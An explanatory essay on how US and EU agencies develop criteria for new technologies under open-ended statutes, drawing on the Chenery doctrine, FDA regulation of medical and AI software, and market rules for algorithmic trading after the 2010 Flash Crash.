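# How regulators learn to oversee new technology when the law gives them no criteria

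## What can an agency do when the law names a goal but no test?

A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature sets up to apply the law in one field, such as medicines, roads or financial markets. The legislature gives it a duty and powers, often through an open-ended statute, which sets a goal such as reasonable safety but leaves the agency to choose the criteria for judging whether a product is acceptable. Legislators have good reason to write laws this way, since they cannot foresee what companies will build. The lack of criteria becomes apparent when a new kind of product arrives and somebody has to decide whether the company may sell it.

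When the law has named a goal but no test, US agencies have worked out their own tests for medical software, algorithmic trading (buying and selling financial assets by computer program) and self-driving cars, mostly one decision at a time. Authorities in Europe and the United States now face the same problem with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them.

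Suppose a company makes a pad that goes under a mattress, with software that tracks the sleeper's breathing and phones a relative when the breathing stops. In a trial, it catches 194 of 200 dangerous pauses. The law requires reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective, so the agency has to decide whether six misses in 200 are too many. The pad would do worse than a hospital monitor but better than leaving the sleeper alone with no monitor, and the statute doesn't specify which comparison the agency should use.

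### How open the statutes are, and who must act first

The laws that govern these fields differ in their wording and also in who has to make the first move.

| Field | Governing words | Who must act first | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" | The company, which needs the agency's permission before sale for most devices above the lowest risk class | How much evidence is enough, and how much risk a benefit justifies |
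| Motor vehicles (US) | "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury; "defect" | The agency: manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency must then find a defect or a breach of a standard | When a risk becomes unreasonable, and compared with what |
| Securities and derivatives (US) | Bans on manipulation and on "manipulative or deceptive" schemes | The agency, which must find a violation after the trades | Which patterns of trading count, and what proves intent |
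| General-purpose AI models (EU) | A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks | The company, which must notify the European Commission and carry out the duty, but needs no permission to sell | How much risk may remain |

The device standard is more specific than it looks, because Congress also told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh probable benefit to health against probable risk, for the patients and use that the label describes. The vehicle statute has no similar instruction for defects. Courts have dealt with market fraud for a very long time, so typical cases of manipulation are familiar, and the difficulty is with borderline ones. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also works differently from the other market bans. As Deacon (2024) points out in *Chenery II Revisited*, it forbids only what an agency rule has made unlawful, so the regulator had to write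 a rule before it could condemn anybody under that section. The rule it wrote was almost as broad as the statute.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves a different gap. It lists what providers of the most capable general-purpose models must do about systemic risk, but sets no level of remaining risk at which they have done enough. The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to those models. Providers must evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attack, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

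Companies and agencies behave differently depending on whether the agency judges a company before or after it acts. Givati (2014), in *Game Theory and the Structure of Administrative Law*, describes two problems with judging afterward. In the holdup problem, an agency is tempted to be strict with a company that has built a factory, because the company cannot easily move it. Companies foresee this and build in another country. In the leniency problem, a city hesitates to condemn a doubtful apartment block once families have moved in, and builders foresee that too. Requiring permission in advance removes both temptations, but every company then has to wait for an answer. By this reasoning, a carmaker with a million vehicles on the road has more reason to hope for leniency than the maker of a breathing pad that has not yet been sold.

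### Six instruments

An agency can answer the question about the pad in six main ways. Their names are American, but the European Commission has rough counterparts, including implementing acts, guidelines and decisions addressed to a single company.

Rulemaking produces a binding general rule. Mayton, in *The Legislative Resolution of the Rulemaking Versus Adjudication Problem in Agency Lawmaking*, sets out the usual steps under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the statute that governs how US agencies act. The agency publishes a notice of its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Anyone interested may send in data, views or arguments. The agency then publishes the final rule at least thirty days before it takes effect. For the pad, such a rule might require every home breathing monitor to catch 98 percent of pauses longer than twenty seconds in a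 specified test. The rule would bind all makers, and it would bind the agency until the agency changed it through the same procedure. Rulemaking is slow, and the pad could be in its third version before the rule was finished. Deacon cites a 2009 study in which Congress's auditors found that sixteen rules took about four years each on average, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen.

Adjudication decides a single matter, such as one application or one alleged violation, by an order that binds the parties. Officials may simply read a file, which can take months, or hold a contested hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, which can take years if there are appeals. US law treats granting a license as adjudication, so premarket review, in which an agency must clear or approve a product before sale, is a form of adjudication. Suppose the pad's maker applies, and the agency approves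 a 97 percent catch rate for adults who do not already need a hospital monitor and gives its reasons. The order formally settles nothing for other companies, but the next applicant will cite the 97 percent, and the agency must then either follow its earlier reasoning or explain why it is departing from it.

Guidance is an agency's published statement of how it reads the law or will use its discretion. Guidance is not legally binding, and the agency can usually issue it without the full rulemaking procedure, often within months. For example, guidance might recommend a trial with 300 sleepers, some of them with heart failure. A maker could try to prove the pad's safety another way, but few would when the agency has described what it wants to see.

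An interpretive letter answers one company's question before the company acts. Givati calls such letters advance rulings and includes among them the no-action letters of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. In a no-action letter, the staff typically say they would not recommend enforcement if the company did exactly what it described. A reply may take weeks or months, and it protects the company only on the facts in its request. Suppose the pad's maker asks whether it needs permission if the software only charts the night's breathing and doesn't call anyone. If the staff say it doesn't need permission and the letter becomes public, competitors will redesign their own pads to fit it.

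In enforcement, the agency accuses a company of breaking the law, either before its own tribunal or in court. Many such cases end in a settlement, in which the company accepts terms and the agency drops the case. If the maker had sold the pad as a sleep aid without asking anyone, and a sleeper had died, the company might have settled after an investigation of a year or more, agreeing to pay a penalty, add a second alarm and report every miss. Those terms would have bound only that company, but lawyers for other companies would have studied them.

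An information order is a demand for records or data, with penalties for refusal. It sets no criterion, but it gives the agency evidence for building one, such as the number of missed pauses across ten makers and 40,000 bedrooms. An agency can send an order to one company within days or weeks, but it usually needs clearance from the White House budget office to make a standing demand on ten or more.

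An agency that relies on the last five instruments and rarely makes rules will leave its criteria scattered across decisions, letters, guidance and settlements. A newcomer has to read much of this accumulated practice to learn what the agency expects.

### The Chenery decision

US agencies are allowed to make policy this way because of a dispute over shares in a utility company. In 1935 Congress ordered utility holding companies to reorganize and told the SEC to approve only plans that were "fair and equitable". Christopher Chenery, president of the Federal Water Service Corporation, began submitting plans in 1937. Lawson and Postell recount what followed in *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine*. While the plans were pending, Chenery bought the company's preferred stock on the open market, because its holders would own nearly all of the new company and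 a rival buyer threatened his control. He reported the purchases to the SEC. No statute, regulation or court decision forbade them, and the SEC accepted that his reasons were legitimate. It still refused any plan that treated those shares the same as the other preferred stock, since other insiders might abuse the same opportunity.

The Supreme Court heard the case twice. In 1943 it set aside the SEC's order by 4 to 3, because the SEC had claimed only to apply principles from earlier court decisions, and those decisions did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result again, this time relying on its own judgment of what the statute required. Chenery's side argued that the SEC could set a new standard only through a general rule, which could apply only to future purchases. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), known as *Chenery II*, the Court sided with the SEC.

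The Court reasoned that the statute obliged the SEC to say whether the plan was fair, so the SEC could not approve a plan it thought unfair merely because no rule covered the point. The Court accepted that rules are often preferable, but it named three kinds of problem that an agency may need to handle case by case: one it could not reasonably have foreseen, one it has too little experience with to turn its tentative view into a rule, and one too specialized and variable for any general rule to capture. A new technology can easily present all three. The Court held that the choice between rule and case "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". On fairness to Chenery, it reasoned that every first decision on a question applies to conduct that has already happened, whether a court or an agency makes it, and that a judge must weigh the harm this causes against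 the harm of a result contrary to the statute.

Justice Jackson, dissenting, called this "administrative authoritarianism". Lawson and Postell note that only four justices signed the majority opinion. A fifth agreed with the result alone, two dissented and two took no part.

### For and against policy by decision

Phillips (2021), in *A Change of Policy*, argues for adjudication on practical grounds. An agency deciding a real application or injury claim learns from facts, while in rulemaking it must often guess at hypothetical cases. Adjudication also lets the agency take a small step, watch what happens and correct itself in the next case, and it lets the agency act against evasions that no drafter of rules had foreseen. Phillips writes that rulemaking was once quicker, but that courts, presidents and Congress have since added so many requirements that this advantage has largely gone.

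Phillips also expects adjudication to widen participation, because people who live beside a plant that emits toxic fumes are more likely to attend a hearing about that plant than to comment on a national rule about chemicals. This argument is the weakest one when applied to products like the breathing pad, because neighbors have no hearing to attend when officials review a company's confidential file. Phillips recognizes that agencies would have to open up their procedures, for example by publishing notices of pending cases and accepting briefs from outsiders. Phillips also would not use adjudication for everything. An agency could hardly create a quarterly reporting form while deciding a case, because the first company it charged would have had no warning that the form existed.

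The objections are partly about fairness and partly about legal authority. Judge Henry Friendly argued in the 1960s that people in similar circumstances should be treated alike, and that companies need stable standards to plan. Mayton argues that Congress had already decided the matter in the 1946 Act. The Act defines a rule as an agency statement of "future effect" that prescribes law or policy, requires public notice and comment for rules, and excludes rules from its definition of an order. On that reading, an agency that announces general policy in a case evades a mandatory procedure. Deacon's history is evidence against this reading. Agencies were already making policy through cases before 1946, and Congress considered but did not enact a draft that declared a preference for rulemaking.

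Lawson and Postell go further and question whether Congress could authorize the practice. They argue that Congress can give an agency only power that it has itself, and that the Constitution requires Congress to act through general laws for the future when it burdens people's life, liberty or property. Congress may not, for instance, pass an act that punishes a named person or makes past conduct criminal. An agency that creates a new standard and applies it to what someone has already done is therefore using a power that Congress could not give it. Lawson and Postell concede that the argument is not airtight and that it rests on the Constitution's original meaning, not on present case law. They also confine it to decisions that take away life, liberty or property, and expect the largest effects at the agencies for labor relations, fair trade and drug enforcement. None of the three oversees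 medical devices, securities or cars. In those fields, the objection would still be stronger in some cases than in others. A trader who pays a penalty for a pattern of orders that nobody had yet condemned is in nearly the same position as Chenery, while a company that has not yet sold its breathing pad has much less to complain of when the agency says no.

Deacon defends the 1947 decision on the ground that policymaking by adjudication is unavoidable, not that it is the better method, and allows that rulemaking may well be superior in many circumstances. An agency with a duty to decide must approve or refuse each application. Administrative law also requires it to give reasons, and to treat later cases consistently or explain the difference. Together, these obligations make each decision in an unsettled area a policy for the next. Approving the breathing pad would set a policy just as refusing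 it would. For the same reason, Deacon thinks Chenery wanted new law in his own favor, and that Jackson's complaint misdescribes this.

Deacon doubts that judges could find a stable way to strike down agency decisions for being too general. How widely a ruling reaches depends on how many other companies share the relevant facts, which the agency does not control. In a 1984 case, an appeals court faulted the Federal Reserve for deciding about a whole category of bank account without studying the particular bank's customers. Deacon answers that if those customers were like other banks' customers, a closer study would have changed nothing, and that a rule against general reasoning would only push agencies to hide their real grounds. The argument is strongest where companies must ask permission, because the agency then has to decide. It is weaker for enforcement, where the agency picks its targets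 and could have written a rule first. Deacon concedes that a run of enforcement cases is more likely to reflect a deliberate choice, but expects courts to find little trace of that choice in the record of any one case.

The remaining objection is that applying a new standard to past conduct is unfair. Deacon would treat this as another policy decision that the agency must justify. The agency could exempt the company in the case, or order changes for the future without imposing a fine. Deacon would therefore abandon a limit set by a 1969 Supreme Court decision, *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* The National Labor Relations Board, which supervises union elections, had announced in one case that employers must hand over lists of their workers, but had excused the employer in that case. A majority of the justices thought this improper because a purely forward-looking policy is a rule and needs the rulemaking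 procedure. This pushes agencies to apply a new policy to the party in the case, who had no notice of it.

OnLabor's *The Trouble with Policing Adjudicatory Rulemaking* takes the opposite view and would keep only one limit, that an agency announcing a rule in a case must apply it there. The proposal responds to a stricter ruling in March 2026, when a divided federal appeals court rejected a labor board policy as "a rulemaking disguised as the adjudication of a dispute", in the words of Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections* (2026).

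## How did the US Food and Drug Administration work out rules for medical software?

Most makers of new medical devices need the FDA's permission before sale, but for decades it was unclear which software makers needed it. Congress gave the FDA power to review devices before sale in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, a year before the Apple II personal computer appeared. The law defines a device as an instrument, machine, contrivance or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but in 1976 it did not mention software.

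Officials therefore had to decide which programs are devices and what the makers of those programs must prove. They have decided which programs are devices mostly through guidance, and have set the standard of proof mostly by ruling on applications. The guidance has shifted back and forth more than the rulings have.

### A draft that lasted eighteen years

By the mid-1980s software had spread widely in medicine, and people disagreed about its legal status. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) recounts how Vincent Brannigan, a professor of consumer economics, told a House committee in 1986 that FDA staff thought of software as "some kind of new bedpan". Brannigan accepted that software inside a device is part of the device. But a program that compares a patient's symptoms with stored data, and never examines or treats anyone, seemed to him closer to an idea than to an instrument.

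The FDA took the opposite view and announced in a 1987 draft policy, revised in 1989, that it would treat some standalone programs as devices. It argued that such programs work together with medical hardware and that the word "contrivance" was broad enough to include them. The draft would have exempted programs whose output a competent person could check before it affected a patient. The agency never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005 because software had become too varied and complex for the policy.

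In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) uses this history to test an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu had argued that an agency facing a disruptive product should rely on "threats", or warnings in guidance or letters about what it might do, instead of rules and formal cases. Threats burden companies less than rules do, are easy to revise, and keep the agency from locking in a bad standard too early. Cortez finds that the FDA did almost exactly this with software and that the approach failed. The agency's tentative position became the default and grew outdated during a revolution in computing. Cortez thinks that an agency rarely escapes such inertia without a tragedy or some other large failure.

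Even deaths may not be enough to produce effective rules. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients fatal overdoses. Its maker had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking whether it suited the new one. Kim argues that the nonbinding guidance the FDA issued over the following decades did little to address the complexity of reusing software in this way.

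Cortez contrasts the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet services. The FCC also began with nonbinding principles, published in 2005 and covering internet access, but it turned them into binding rules in 2010. Cortez recommends using threats only as a short step toward binding action. An agency that fears acting too soon can still experiment with a rule's timing, for instance by giving it an expiry date.

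The FCC's later history makes its example less attractive. A federal court struck down most of the 2010 rules in January 2014. The FCC wrote new ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court set them aside in January 2025. Binding rules did not give internet companies much stability, although the public could comment on each proposal and opponents could challenge the final rules in court.

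The FDA returned to the question of which software to regulate in September 2013, with guidance on mobile medical apps. It would regulate an app that turned a phone into a medical device, such as one that recorded the heart's electrical activity through an attachment. It would not regulate electronic textbooks and similar apps, because they were not devices. Some other apps might meet the legal definition of a device but posed little risk, such as simple tools for tracking one's own health information. For these the agency announced enforcement discretion, meaning that it did not intend to enforce the law's requirements. Officials can withdraw enforcement discretion without changing a rule, which suits an agency that is still unsure but creates a risk for companies that build a business on it.

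### Congress draws a line, and the FDA tries certifying companies

In December 2016 Congress settled part of the boundary itself. The 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device, including administrative programs, electronic patient records and tools for a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. It also took out some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide about a patient's care. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions. To escape FDA oversight, a program must meet all of them:

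1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from a device that acquires signals.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition returns to the idea behind the 1989 draft that a competent person who can check the output is a safeguard. A program that matches a patient's record against published guidelines and shows its sources could qualify. The breathing pad is ineligible because it analyzes a continuous signal and phones a relative instead of advising a doctor.

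For software that remained under its authority, the FDA tried to judge companies instead of products. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, for a pilot called Software Precertification. Under the plan, companies that had shown what Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, called "a culture of quality and organizational excellence" could sell certain products after a shorter review or none (quoted in Cortez, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*). This approach was attractive because a software company may update a product many times a year, and the FDA, as Cortez notes, has long lacked the staff and expertise to review sophisticated software in depth.

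The pilot ended in September 2022 because the statute did not allow for the approach it was testing. Congress had let the FDA decide how much assurance of safety is reasonable, but required it to classify and clear individual products, so the agency could not create a separate route to market for companies it trusted. It could only try out its methods on the few suitable products that pilot companies submitted through existing routes. The FDA concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

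### How one decision about stroke software became a precedent

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class III devices generally have to prove safety and effectiveness independently, through premarket approval. Any device of a kind not sold before May 1976 goes into class III automatically, however harmless it is, unless the FDA acts. Most companies avoid this by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to a predicate device, meaning one already on the market that does not need premarket approval. They do this in a filing called a 510(k), after a section of the statute.

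A low-risk device with no predicate used to stay in class III. In 1997 Congress created De Novo classification, which lets the FDA place a new kind of device in class I or II. At first, a company could request it only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k). Since 2012, companies have been able to apply directly.

On September 29, 2017, the company Viz.ai asked the FDA for a De Novo classification of ContaCT. This program analyzes CT scans for signs of a stroke caused by a blocked large artery in the brain, and alerts a specialist while the hospital reads the scan in the usual way. Innolitics' *ContaCT*, drawn from FDA records, reports that for part of its evidence Viz.ai used past radiology reports to work out how long specialists normally waited to hear about such cases, and compared that with ContaCT's results in a separate study. As with the breathing pad, the statute did not specify the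 comparison, and here the FDA accepted evidence that measured the software against ordinary care.

The agency granted the request on February 13, 2018. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) gives the reasoning. Although only one company had applied, the FDA defined a general type of device. Software of this type tells named clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. It does not point to a particular place in the image, so a program that circled the suspected clot would fall outside the type. It also does not remove any scan from the queue, and the hospital still reads scans as usual.

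The FDA then listed what could go wrong. The software might miss an urgent scan and delay treatment, or raise a false alarm that pushes other patients' scans down the queue. It might also fail altogether. Hospitals might use it on the wrong patients or with incompatible scanners, and doctors might treat an alert as a diagnosis.

The FDA addressed these risks with special controls, which are conditions that every product of the type must meet. The maker has to describe its algorithms and their limits, set its test protocol in advance, and show that the product triages scans effectively, for example by getting urgent ones reviewed sooner. The test data must include enough cases to estimate performance for each important patient group and type of scan. The label must describe the intended patients, compatible scanners, situations in which the software may fail, and test results with their statistical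 uncertainty.

These controls set no minimum accuracy. They require "an appropriate measure" of clinical effectiveness without specifying one, so a later applicant has to look at what the FDA accepted for ContaCT.

In January 2020 the agency added the device type and its controls to the Code of Federal Regulations. It did not first publish a proposal for comment, because a De Novo classification is legally a decision on one company's request. Mayton's objection that agencies use cases to make what are really rules fits this procedure unusually well, because the outcome of a single application now binds companies that took no part in it. But the FDA has a good answer, since Congress created the procedure and gave the decision this effect.

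From then on, another maker could file a 510(k) instead of a De Novo request. The maker must show that its product has the same intended use as the predicate. If the technology differs, it must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Viz.ai's stroke detection software*, a radiology news report, described this opening for later products as an important part of the decision.

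Viz.ai also used this route. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the company filed for Viz ICH, which looks for bleeding inside the skull, on December 30, 2019. On March 18, 2020, the agency found it substantially equivalent and placed it in the device type created for ContaCT. In October 2022 the FDA (2022) cleared Viz LVO, with ContaCT as its predicate. Each product the agency clears this way can serve as a predicate for later ones.

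ContaCT was one of several such decisions. Abbineni and Allison's *A Brief Chronology of Computer-Assisted Device Evolution* begins with a 1998 program that pointed out suspicious areas on mammograms and had to go through premarket approval. Between 2017 and 2020, the FDA used De Novo decisions to create device types for software that helps diagnose breast lesions, detects wrist fractures, or guides a person taking an ultrasound image. In 2020 it also moved medical image analyzers, the 1998 program's category, from class III to class II, according to RAPS's *FDA Classifies Three Radiology Devices Into Class II*. By then the agency had two decades of experience with the technology and was prepared to drop the premarket approval it had required when the technology was unfamiliar.

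### Approving updates before anyone has written them

Clearance applies to the product that the FDA reviewed, and a significant change may require a new submission. This is awkward for machine-learning software, which its makers can often improve by training it on more data. The FDA acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive artificial intelligence". In April 2019, the agency published a discussion paper proposing that companies describe changes in advance.

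This became the predetermined change control plan. The FDA again made individual decisions before it set general policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020. Congress expressly authorized them in December 2022. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, four years after companies and reviewers began agreeing on plans.

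A plan has three parts, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The company describes the changes it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results each version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again, provided it follows the protocol.

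Suppose a program like ContaCT came with such a plan, and hospitals began buying a new model of CT scanner. The plan might let the company retrain the software on scans from that model. Under the protocol, the company would test the new version on scans it had not used for training, taken from several hospitals. The software would still have to catch at least 90 percent of blockages without raising more false alarms. If the new version passed, the company could release it, update the label and tell users what had changed. It would also monitor the new version's performance and return hospitals to the old one if necessary.

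The same plan would not let the company extend the software to bleeding in the brain. That would be a new use with different errors and consequences, so the company would have to file a new submission, as Viz.ai did for Viz ICH. Skipping a planned test could also require a new submission, even for a change listed in the plan. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), the draft guidance clearly barred plans from changing the patients or conditions a device is intended for, but in the final version the FDA was willing to consider some of these changes.

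King & Spalding's lawyers doubt that the guidance works for software that keeps learning while in use. The FDA expects a company to verify and validate the entire device after each change, which is hard if the software changes itself in every hospital. This has mattered little so far because, as Kim observes, all current medical AI models are locked, meaning they do not change after training.

A change control plan achieves part of what Precertification was meant to achieve, since a company can make minor updates without a new submission each time. It also fits the statute better, because each FDA decision is still about a particular product.

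### Did the guidance go beyond the statute?

As it made these decisions, the FDA kept issuing guidance on which software Congress had exempted. In 2022 it published a strict reading of the Cures Act's four conditions. Under that reading, software was a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported urgent decisions.

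Evans, Bihorac and Rosenthal (2024), in *The Challenges of Regulating Information as Medicine*, argue that the FDA had departed from a workable division of labor by taking back some judgments about the quality of medical information that Congress had left to the medical profession. They add that the First Amendment limits the FDA's power over information, even if the agency considers it a product. They also argue that a distant regulator is poorly placed to judge tools whose risks depend on where and how a doctor uses them.

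Parts of this complaint are persuasive. The statute uses the word "recommendations" but doesn't require software to offer several at once. As Covington points out, a developer could have had to add options just to satisfy the rule when only one was clinically appropriate. The complaint is weaker for urgent decisions, because Congress required that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and someone with two minutes to act may not be able to. Evans and colleagues themselves consider this requirement a challenge, because the FDA has not worked out how explainable a program must be for a doctor to check it.

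On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the guidance and conceded much of this in practice, but not in law. It still reads the statute as covering software that gives a single recommendation, but it intends to use enforcement discretion where only one option is clinically appropriate. It also moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth. This answers the objection based on the statute's text but leaves most software for urgent decisions regulated.

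*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) shows how fine the new distinctions are. A program can predict a patient's future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review, unless it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. The guidance is unclear on whether a prediction for next month needs review.

The agency also revised its guidance on wellness products, and more substantially. In a 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, it had said that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease, so the product was a medical device whatever WHOOP claimed about it. Under the new guidance, a noninvasive wearable may estimate blood pressure or blood glucose if the maker offers the figure only for wellness and avoids medical claims. Any values that resemble clinical ones need validation.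 Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the clarity. In their experience, when small, cautious companies asked the FDA about features like those that large technology companies already sold, the agency told them that theirs were medical devices.

They also ask whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can mislead a doctor. The FDA made both changes without inviting public comment. Cortez feared that nonbinding positions would become entrenched, but the WHOOP episode shows that they can also change too easily. The agency abandoned its position within months, and companies had no chance to argue about the replacement.

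Lawyers disagree about how much the policy changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Covington sees no fundamental deregulation of decision support. Both views can be right if most of the change was in wellness products.

### Was software ever a device?

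Kim argues that the FDA made a category error in the 1980s when it called software a device, and repeated the error when it treated AI as software. Kim compares the original decision to classifying methods for peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. Programmers write ordinary software step by step to do a particular job, so a reviewer can check the code. A machine-learning model is a set of statistical relationships found in data, and reviewers have no simple way to tell whether it uses the right parts of an image.

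Kim thinks this makes clearance by comparison unsuitable. The FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024, and 96 percent of all authorized AI devices have gone through the 510(k) pathway, which Kim says was designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing. Kim would consider moving medical AI to the FDA's drug center or setting up a new center for it.

The legal part of this argument is now hard to defend. When Congress excluded certain "software functions" from the definition of a device in 2016, it implied that other software could be a device, and in 2022 it amended the same law to authorize change control plans. Kim acknowledges the 2016 amendment and accepts that long practice has firmly established software as a type of device.

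The criticism of 510(k) is too broad as well. A company that follows ContaCT has to submit performance tests and report results for important groups of patients. But those controls don't specify how to measure success, so Kim is right to worry about what a comparison proves. Two models can do the same job with the same average accuracy and fail on different patients. Moving AI to the drug center might bring more clinical trials, but officials there would still have to decide how much evidence is enough and how to handle updates.

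### Generative AI

The FDA's method is hard to apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, because the same program can give many different answers. By September 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them was generative. The FDA has given a few generative tools "breakthrough" status, including software that drafts chest X-ray reports. It has also admitted some to a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

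On August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative devices, much as it had for machine learning in 2019. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains the proposals. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts, from only informing people to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. It is also considering a review modeled on the training and licensing of doctors. Developers would first run standard tests of the software's medical knowledge and safety, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the software silently alongside normal care.

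The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products more closely afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Kim worries more that the agency would agree to it, because its record of monitoring products after sale is poor.

Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model from another company. Covington's lawyers report that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, while the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. The agency has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the three device classes. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly leaves open whether the ideas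 fall within the agency's legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and that decisions on individual products may guide companies until then, as they did with change control plans. The FDA can make those decisions only if companies apply. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many are staying with tools that need no FDA review, because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." While companies wait for the FDA to announce its criteria, it has fewer applications to learn from.

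The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but asks for refinements and wants software outside the legal definition of a device left alone. Hospital and doctor groups want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of their products, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). In early November 2026, the agency still planned to develop a policy, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

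## How did market regulators work out rules for algorithmic trading?

Trading firms do not need a regulator's permission to switch on a new trading program, so market regulators, unlike the FDA, have had no applications to learn from. They have learned mostly from programs that went wrong in live markets. In the United States, the SEC oversees trading in shares and share options. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something at a fixed price on a later date, and most other derivatives.

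The SEC wrote one broad rule on trading systems and showed what it required through settlements with firms that had accidents. The CFTC spent seven years on a detailed rule and then dropped it. The European Union put much more of the detail into binding law, but supervisors still had to explain what it meant.

### Rules made for a trading pit

EU law treats trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically sets individual parameters of an order, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). The parameters include price, size and timing. A program that only chooses which exchange receives the order does not count. Some trading programs split a pension fund's large sale into small orders over an afternoon. High-frequency traders use programs that can place and cancel an order within a few thousandths of a second.

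US futures rules developed when people traded by shouting in a pit. According to the CFTC (2015), traders often wrote their orders on paper and noted the time to the nearest minute, and the agency's rules required "non-erasable ink" for certain orders. By October 2014, electronic platforms handled over 95 percent of futures trading on exchanges, and trades with a program on at least one side made up more than 60 percent of the volume.

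The laws against manipulation were poorly suited to algorithmic trading because they depended on what a trader intended. A firm whose program bought billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake had not intended to buy them, and the statutes gave no test of how carefully it should have checked its software. Even when a trader did mean to deceive others, intent was hard to prove, because programs used for honest trading also cancel most of their orders.

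### The Flash Crash and the market access rule

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Staff of the two agencies traced the start of the Flash Crash to one large investor, whose program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In a passage quoted in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the staff warned that an automated sale can set off extreme price movements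 in a stressed market, especially if the program takes no account of price. The investor's program had worked as designed, so a test for faulty code would not have caught the problem. A ban on fraud would not have prevented it either.

The SEC adopted its market access rule that November. It had proposed the rule in January, before the crash, though people often describe it as a response to the crash. The SEC's main worry in January was "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no checks on the way. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

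Under the rule, a broker must block orders before they reach the exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. With few exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Several commenters wanted exchanges to run some of the checks, since an exchange could treat every order alike, but the SEC kept the main responsibility with brokers.

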